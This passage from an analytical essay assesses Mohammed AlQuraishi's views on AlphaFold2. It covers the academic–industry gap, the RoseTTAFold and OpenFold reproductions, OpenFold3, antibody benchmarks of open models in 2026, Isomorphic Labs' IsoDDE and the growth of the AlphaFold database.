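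He thought cropping was probably the most important example. Part of what he had praised was the scheme of stitching together two distant fragments of a protein. The network records the separation of two residues only up to 32 positions, so it had no information about how far apart the fragments were, but it still had to predict how they fitted together. AlQuraishi argued that this taught the network a real property of proteins, that beyond a certain distance along the chain the exact separation hardly matters. His correction of 27 July matters here because the CASP14 model did not use the scheme, so its accuracy is no evidence for that idea. Ordinary cropping is still impressive, since a network trained on fragments of at most 384 residues correctly arranged the domains of a 2,180-residue protein in a prediction DeepMind made after CASP14.

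Ensembling was his counterexample, because it had taken so much computation for what looked like a very marginal gain. He suspected that DeepMind had discovered this only after CASP14, and the paper confirms it.

Jumper's slides also support the view that ideas mattered. After the first AlphaFold, his team tried predicting structures without evolutionary information, partly to force itself to abandon its highly tuned older system. Around October 2018, it fed the first AlphaFold's distance predictions into an early structure module. The result was about 2 GDT points worse than the published system, but it convinced the team that predicting structures end to end would work. The team later switched to attention that alternates between rows and columns of the alignment, and saw better results almost immediately.

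Still, computing power mattered more than AlQuraishi's conclusion suggests. The eleven days on 128 processor cores that DeepMind reported cover only one training run with the finished method. To get the final models, DeepMind first trained a network, used it to predict structures for about 356,000 sequences, kept the confident predictions, and trained again from scratch on a mixture of those and real structures. It did this for five models. The ablation study required training about a dozen more networks, and the published figures don't include the computing used for approaches DeepMind tried and abandoned.

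An efficient design reduces the computing needed for each experiment, but a group with the resources to run many experiments will find the good design sooner. AlQuraishi granted that more public investment in computing would "undoubtedly help" universities, but he thought they would find it harder to build professional software engineering teams.

### What the design leaves out

Bouatta and colleagues were more cautious about AlphaFold2's limits than AlQuraishi was in his post. They warned that the program may miss how a mutation changes a protein's shape, because the mutation changes only one letter in one row of an alignment that may have hundreds of rows. This matters for medicine, where researchers often want to know what a mutation does to a protein.

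They also expected trouble with proteins that have few relatives, and with designed proteins, which may have none. Orf8 was an encouraging exception, because AlphaFold2 reached a GDT_TS of 87 on it from only a few dozen sequences. Jumper and colleagues suggest that the network needs the alignment mainly to find the rough shape, and can then refine that shape largely without the alignment.

It is less clear what the network uses when the evolutionary evidence runs out. AlQuraishi suspected in his post that it had learned some general physics of proteins. He pointed out that removing both IPA and recycling was especially harmful when alignments were shallow, as one would expect if the later stages were doing the folding. He also noted early successes with complexes, which AlphaFold2 was not trained to predict. Abramson (2024) confirms that simple changes to the input soon produced surprisingly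 accurate predictions of how proteins interact. But AlQuraishi mentioned that the biologist Sergey Ovchinnikov had a "compelling" alternative explanation for these successes. The review, unlike the post, says that models based on families of sequences do not learn a physical mapping from sequence to structure.

Even a perfect predictor would not resolve Levinthal's paradox, which is that most small proteins fold in milliseconds to seconds, although a chain of 100 residues trying out shapes at random would need about 10⁵² years to find the right one. Bouatta and colleagues compare AlphaFold2 to a powerful new experimental technique, which provides structures without explaining them. They add that AlphaFold2 learned mostly from crystal structures, so its predictions are best understood as the shapes proteins would take under conditions where they are likely to crystallise, which may differ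 from their shapes in living cells.

They thought researchers might eventually gain some understanding from the network itself by working out what its internal numbers correspond to in a real protein, though that would need better tools for examining neural networks than existed in 2021. They also wrote that each fold may result from so many interacting atoms that no simpler explanation exists.

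## How far behind were university researchers?

AlQuraishi changed his estimate of the gap twice in eight months. Soon after CASP14, he told a friend that academic research would probably have needed ten years to achieve what DeepMind had. The friend thought two years, and AlQuraishi backtracked, wondering if he had been too harsh. After reading the AlphaFold2 paper, he raised his estimate to "at least 5-6 years" in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper*.

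AlQuraishi gave no calculation for his estimate. He seems to have reasoned that DeepMind had combined the equivalent of six or seven solid machine-learning papers into one coherent system, AlphaFold2. Other groups already had some of the pieces. Facebook's researchers had published the MSA Transformer, which learns from alignments by filling in hidden letters, apparently at about the same time. AlQuraishi's own group had spent two years on networks that refine a structure directly in three dimensions, and in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* he called it "a bit painful to get scooped here". His estimate was therefore mostly about how long it would have taken to combine these separate efforts into one program.

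Five to six years from CASP14 is about 2026, close to AlQuraishi's old private forecast of the late 2020s. The July estimate has the same weakness as that forecast because he extrapolated both from his sense of the field. But he had misjudged only DeepMind, and the July estimate is about everyone else.

### RoseTTAFold as a yardstick

Baker's laboratory came close to AlphaFold2 within six months of DeepMind's talk, but its program, RoseTTAFold, incorporated ideas that DeepMind had just announced. RoseTTAFold therefore shows how fast a strong laboratory could follow. AlQuraishi wrote that, rather than comparing RoseTTAFold with the laboratory's previous program, trRosetta, one should compare trRosetta at CASP14 with its predecessor, Rosetta, at CASP13. The laboratory made that earlier advance in two years without AlphaFold2 as a guide. Even that progress, he added, was largely due to the first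 AlphaFold, which trRosetta closely resembled.

On the CASP14 targets, Baek and colleagues found that RoseTTAFold was less accurate than AlphaFold2 but clearly outperformed the two best automatic servers, from Yang Zhang's group and their own, as well as their laboratory's human-guided entry, which had ranked second overall. In the blind CAMEO test, it beat every other server on 69 medium and hard targets between 15 May and 19 June 2021, though AlphaFold2 was not among the servers tested. The improvement over trRosetta also helped the team solve structures from X-ray data. RoseTTAFold's models were accurate enough to solve four data sets that nobody had managed to solve using known structures as a starting point, while trRosetta's models solved none of them.

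The Washington researchers thought their hardware might explain the remaining shortfall, though they also suggested differences in design and DeepMind's heavier use of its network for each prediction. They didn't have enough memory to train on large proteins, so they trained on pairs of separate segments totalling 260 residues, much like the scheme that DeepMind had dropped from its manuscript. Combining predictions from many such pairs gave better structures than predicting the whole protein at once. Because the network had learned to handle breaks in the chain, it could also model complexes of several proteins.

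AlQuraishi chose the better comparison for his question, but we can't use it to estimate how many years behind universities were. It covers one laboratory over one interval, and the second-best method's median backbone error at CASP14 was still nearly three times AlphaFold2's. How long universities would have taken to catch up depends on when somebody would have had the missing ideas, and past scores are a poor guide to that.

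### The "fast and focused" team

In December 2020, AlQuraishi tried to explain why a company had built AlphaFold2 and a university had not. He put the talent of the people who built it first and thought resources had helped. Beyond that, he considered organisation the main factor. DeepMind's researchers had little administrative work, stayed in the same jobs for years and pursued one goal together. University laboratories constantly lose experienced people because their main purpose is to train students and postdocs, who then leave. Students and postdocs also need work they can claim as their own, which makes it hard to get many of them to build one thing. AlQuraishi noted that 18 people shared first authorship of DeepMind's CASP14 abstract, an arrangement he called "wholly foreign to academia".

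AlQuraishi called DeepMind's way of doing research "fast and focused", and thought funders should consider similar teams for some other problems, perhaps in climate science. But he did not want universities to become small copies of DeepMind. Such a team is good at answering a question that someone has already defined, as CASP had done for structure prediction, but he wrote that in most of biology the interesting part is finding the right question.

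AlQuraishi's other reservation was that the problem was solved so quickly. If the work had taken ten years instead of four, several laboratories would have published partial ideas along the way, including some DeepMind never had. Some of these would not have improved structure prediction but might have helped with other problems. DeepMind may have tried many approaches internally, but outsiders would hear only about the one that worked best. Journals also have little interest in a second solution to a solved problem, so the alternatives may never be explored. AlQuraishi blamed academic incentives for this, not DeepMind, and he would still take AlphaFold2 over the "thousand flowers" that might have bloomed without it.

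Later work supports part of this worry. Many current structure-prediction programs are variations on DeepMind's designs. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) describes Protenix, from the Chinese company ByteDance, as modelled after AlphaFold3, DeepMind's 2024 successor to AlphaFold2. Some groups have taken other approaches, such as Biohub (2026), a research organisation in California, which based its system on a language model trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences.

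### Rebuilding AlphaFold2

In July 2021, AlQuraishi expected software engineering to be the hardest part of DeepMind's success for academia to replicate. Seven months earlier, he had written that working on the same problems as DeepMind seemed redundant. His group then took on a large engineering project that followed DeepMind's work very closely.

That project, OpenFold, began because DeepMind had not released AlphaFold2's training code. Its developers posted a preprint in November 2022, sixteen months after DeepMind's paper, and reported that OpenFold, trained from scratch, matched AlphaFold2's accuracy.

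They could then run experiments that had been impossible with the released program. In one, they cut the training data to about 10,000 protein chains, less than a tenth of the usual number, and early in training the network did nearly as well as one given all the data. With only 1,000 chains, it still reached roughly the accuracy of the first AlphaFold. They also removed almost all examples of some basic structural elements, such as helices, and the network still did surprisingly well.

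A common criticism of AlphaFold2 is that it memorises structures and uses them to predict similar proteins. Stephanie Wankowicz, a structural biologist at Vanderbilt University, makes this criticism in Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*. Memorisation probably helps, but it can't fully explain these results from a network trained on hardly any helices.

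OpenFold is good evidence that an academic-led group could do the engineering once it had a design to follow. The group had DeepMind's detailed supplement, and it could check its own version against working code and weights. Researchers had less material to work from when they set out to copy the next program.

### AlphaFold3 and OpenFold3

DeepMind published AlphaFold3 in May 2024. It predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including DNA, RNA and drugs, which makes it more commercially valuable than AlphaFold2. DeepMind withheld the code until November, after hundreds of scientists signed a petition calling for transparency. Science News reported in October 2025 that companies still could not use the program. Wankowicz, who co-wrote the petition, argued that researchers need the code to test how reliable the predictions are and learn what data would improve them.

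AlQuraishi led the effort to build an open equivalent, OpenFold3, which anyone may use commercially. A first preview appeared on 28 October 2025. In March 2026 the OpenFold Consortium, a non-profit group of universities and companies, released a second preview and the training data.

The contributor list in OpenFold's technical report is useful evidence about engineering capacity. It names 64 people, 16 of them on the core team. Another 29 work for companies, including the chip makers NVIDIA and AMD and the drug company Novo Nordisk, and ten work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The team trained the model on 256 NVIDIA H100 processors. Novo Nordisk, Livermore, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the biotechnology company Absci and the University of Bristol provided computing resources.

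Even with this help, small mistakes caused significant problems. The first preview miscalculated which parts of a template belonged to the same chain, and it lacked a filter for templates with many missing residues. After training the second preview, the team discovered that a software library for AMD processors had degraded some of the predicted RNA structures in the training data. Woody Sherman, who chairs the consortium's executive committee, told Science News that only AlphaFold3's creators know some of its settings.

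The team also depended on the AlphaFold2 weights that DeepMind had made public, using them to enlarge its training data with predicted structures for about 13 million sequences.

The second preview came close to matching AlphaFold3. OpenFold reports that the preview did about as well on single proteins and on proteins bound to RNA, and slightly worse on pairs of proteins and on proteins bound to DNA. AlphaFold3 was still the best model overall for proteins bound to small molecules. It also had a clear lead in predicting how antibodies attach to their targets, particularly when the researchers generated many candidate structures and picked the best. The team concluded that no reproduction had matched AlphaFold3 on every type of molecule.

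AlQuraishi's expectation about engineering looks right for a university laboratory working alone. His group got around the problem by borrowing engineers from companies and a national laboratory. Engineering was less clearly a bigger obstacle than computing power, because OpenFold3 needed outside help with both. Baker's laboratory had complained about hardware in 2021, and AlQuraishi wrote in December 2020 that heavy computing requirements had slowed his group's work on three-dimensional networks.

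### Open and closed models in 2026

Some open models overtook AlphaFold3 in 2026, at least on antibodies. ByteDance released Protenix-v1 in February and presented it as the first open model to beat AlphaFold3 with the same training cutoff, model size and amount of computing per prediction. The OpenFold team agreed that it was generally the strongest of the reproductions, but in their tests it too fell short of AlphaFold3 on antibodies. Newer models did better, including ESMFold2, which Biohub released in May, and OpenDDE, which the company Aureka AI Research described in July in *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026).

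The table shows the percentage of antibody–target interfaces that each model predicted acceptably, meaning with a DockQ score above 0.23. DockQ measures how well two molecules fit together, on a scale from 0 to 1. The first two columns come from Tamarind Bio's *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3*, and the third comes from OpenDDE's developers.

| Model | FoldBench | Stricter test | Structures new in 2026 |
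|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold3 | 47.9 | 60.9 | – |
| OpenDDE | 76.1 | 64.5 | 66.4 |
| ESMFold2 | 71.1 | 65.5 | 51.0 |
| Protenix-v2 | 67.1 | 58.2 | – |
| Protenix-v1 | – | – | 50.0 |
| OpenFold3 | – | – | 21.9 |

Tamarind Bio sells access to these models, and it took AlphaFold3's scores from earlier publications instead of running it. On the stricter test, which guards against recent structures leaking into the training data, the lead over AlphaFold3 shrinks to a few points and Protenix-v2 falls behind. OpenDDE's developers also assembled the test in the last column. Still, two separate groups found that ESMFold2 and OpenDDE do well, and OpenFold3 is far behind on this task. The OpenFold Consortium has made antibodies a priority for 2026.

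Outsiders therefore took about two years to overtake AlphaFold3 on one important task, and most of the groups that did so were not from universities. OpenDDE did benefit from academic work, because its developers trained it partly on data the OpenFold team had released.

AlphaFold3's rivals had a published description of the method and knew that it worked, so they did not have to come up with the central ideas or spend years on designs that failed. For that reason, these two years do not support AlQuraishi's friend, and neither do OpenFold's sixteen months. AlQuraishi was estimating how long universities would have needed without DeepMind, and nobody can observe that now, because the slower academic effort effectively ended when AlphaFold2 appeared.

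A closer test of the gap between university and company researchers began on 10 February 2026, when Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's drug-discovery spin-off, announced a model called IsoDDE. Isomorphic Labs (2026) reported that IsoDDE more than doubled AlphaFold3's accuracy on a difficult benchmark for predicting how proteins bind small molecules. The company published very little about the method, and its president, Max Jaderberg, said it had no plans to reveal more. In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, AlQuraishi called IsoDDE "a major advance, on the scale of an AlphaFold4", but added, "The problem, of course, is that we know nothing of the details."

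Outsiders can't tell whether IsoDDE's advance came from ideas or from data. Diego del Alamo of Takeda Pharmaceuticals noted that Isomorphic had sought access to drug companies' private structures. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed the open model Boltz-2, doubted that private data had been essential, because his team was still finding improvements with public data. AlQuraishi was most impressed by IsoDDE's predictions for molecules very different from those in its training data, and suspected that Isomorphic had done "something pretty novel".

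Five months later, OpenDDE's developers claimed in their abstract to match IsoDDE's accuracy, but their own comparison on antibodies shows a gap. They still made fast progress without a published method to follow. However, they too started from AlphaFold3's design, and antibodies are only one of the tasks on which IsoDDE did well.

AlQuraishi had partly foreseen this situation. In December 2020 he predicted that DeepMind would push seriously into small molecules for commercial reasons, and that some of the work might end up "entirely locked up from view". He thought data would be a major obstacle because companies held much of it. The Federated OpenFold3 Initiative is an attempt to get around this. Five drug companies each train OpenFold3 on their own 4,000 to 8,000 protein–drug pairs and share the resulting models, but keep the structures private.

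He also expected DeepMind to run out of problems that suited one large team and to split its people among smaller projects. Randolph's August 2026 article, *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, reported that the company had done so. The article describes AlphaFold's original task as largely accomplished, with researchers elsewhere already continuing the work.

### The database since 2021

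While Isomorphic kept its best model private, DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute continued to give away predictions. Their database opened with about 350,000 structures and now has more than 260 million, according to EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*. EMBL's *Millions of protein complexes added to AlphaFold database* reports that the database had 3.4 million users in 190 countries by March 2026, when its operators added predicted complexes of several proteins.

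AlQuraishi had expected changes to structures to be a continuing concern, and the growth also gives some indication of how often they happen. EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database release notes* report that between versions 4 and 6, about 175 million entries stayed the same, fewer than 300,000 changed, and 39 million disappeared when the operators matched the database to a newer catalogue of known proteins. A biologist returning to an old prediction was therefore far more likely to find it missing than altered.
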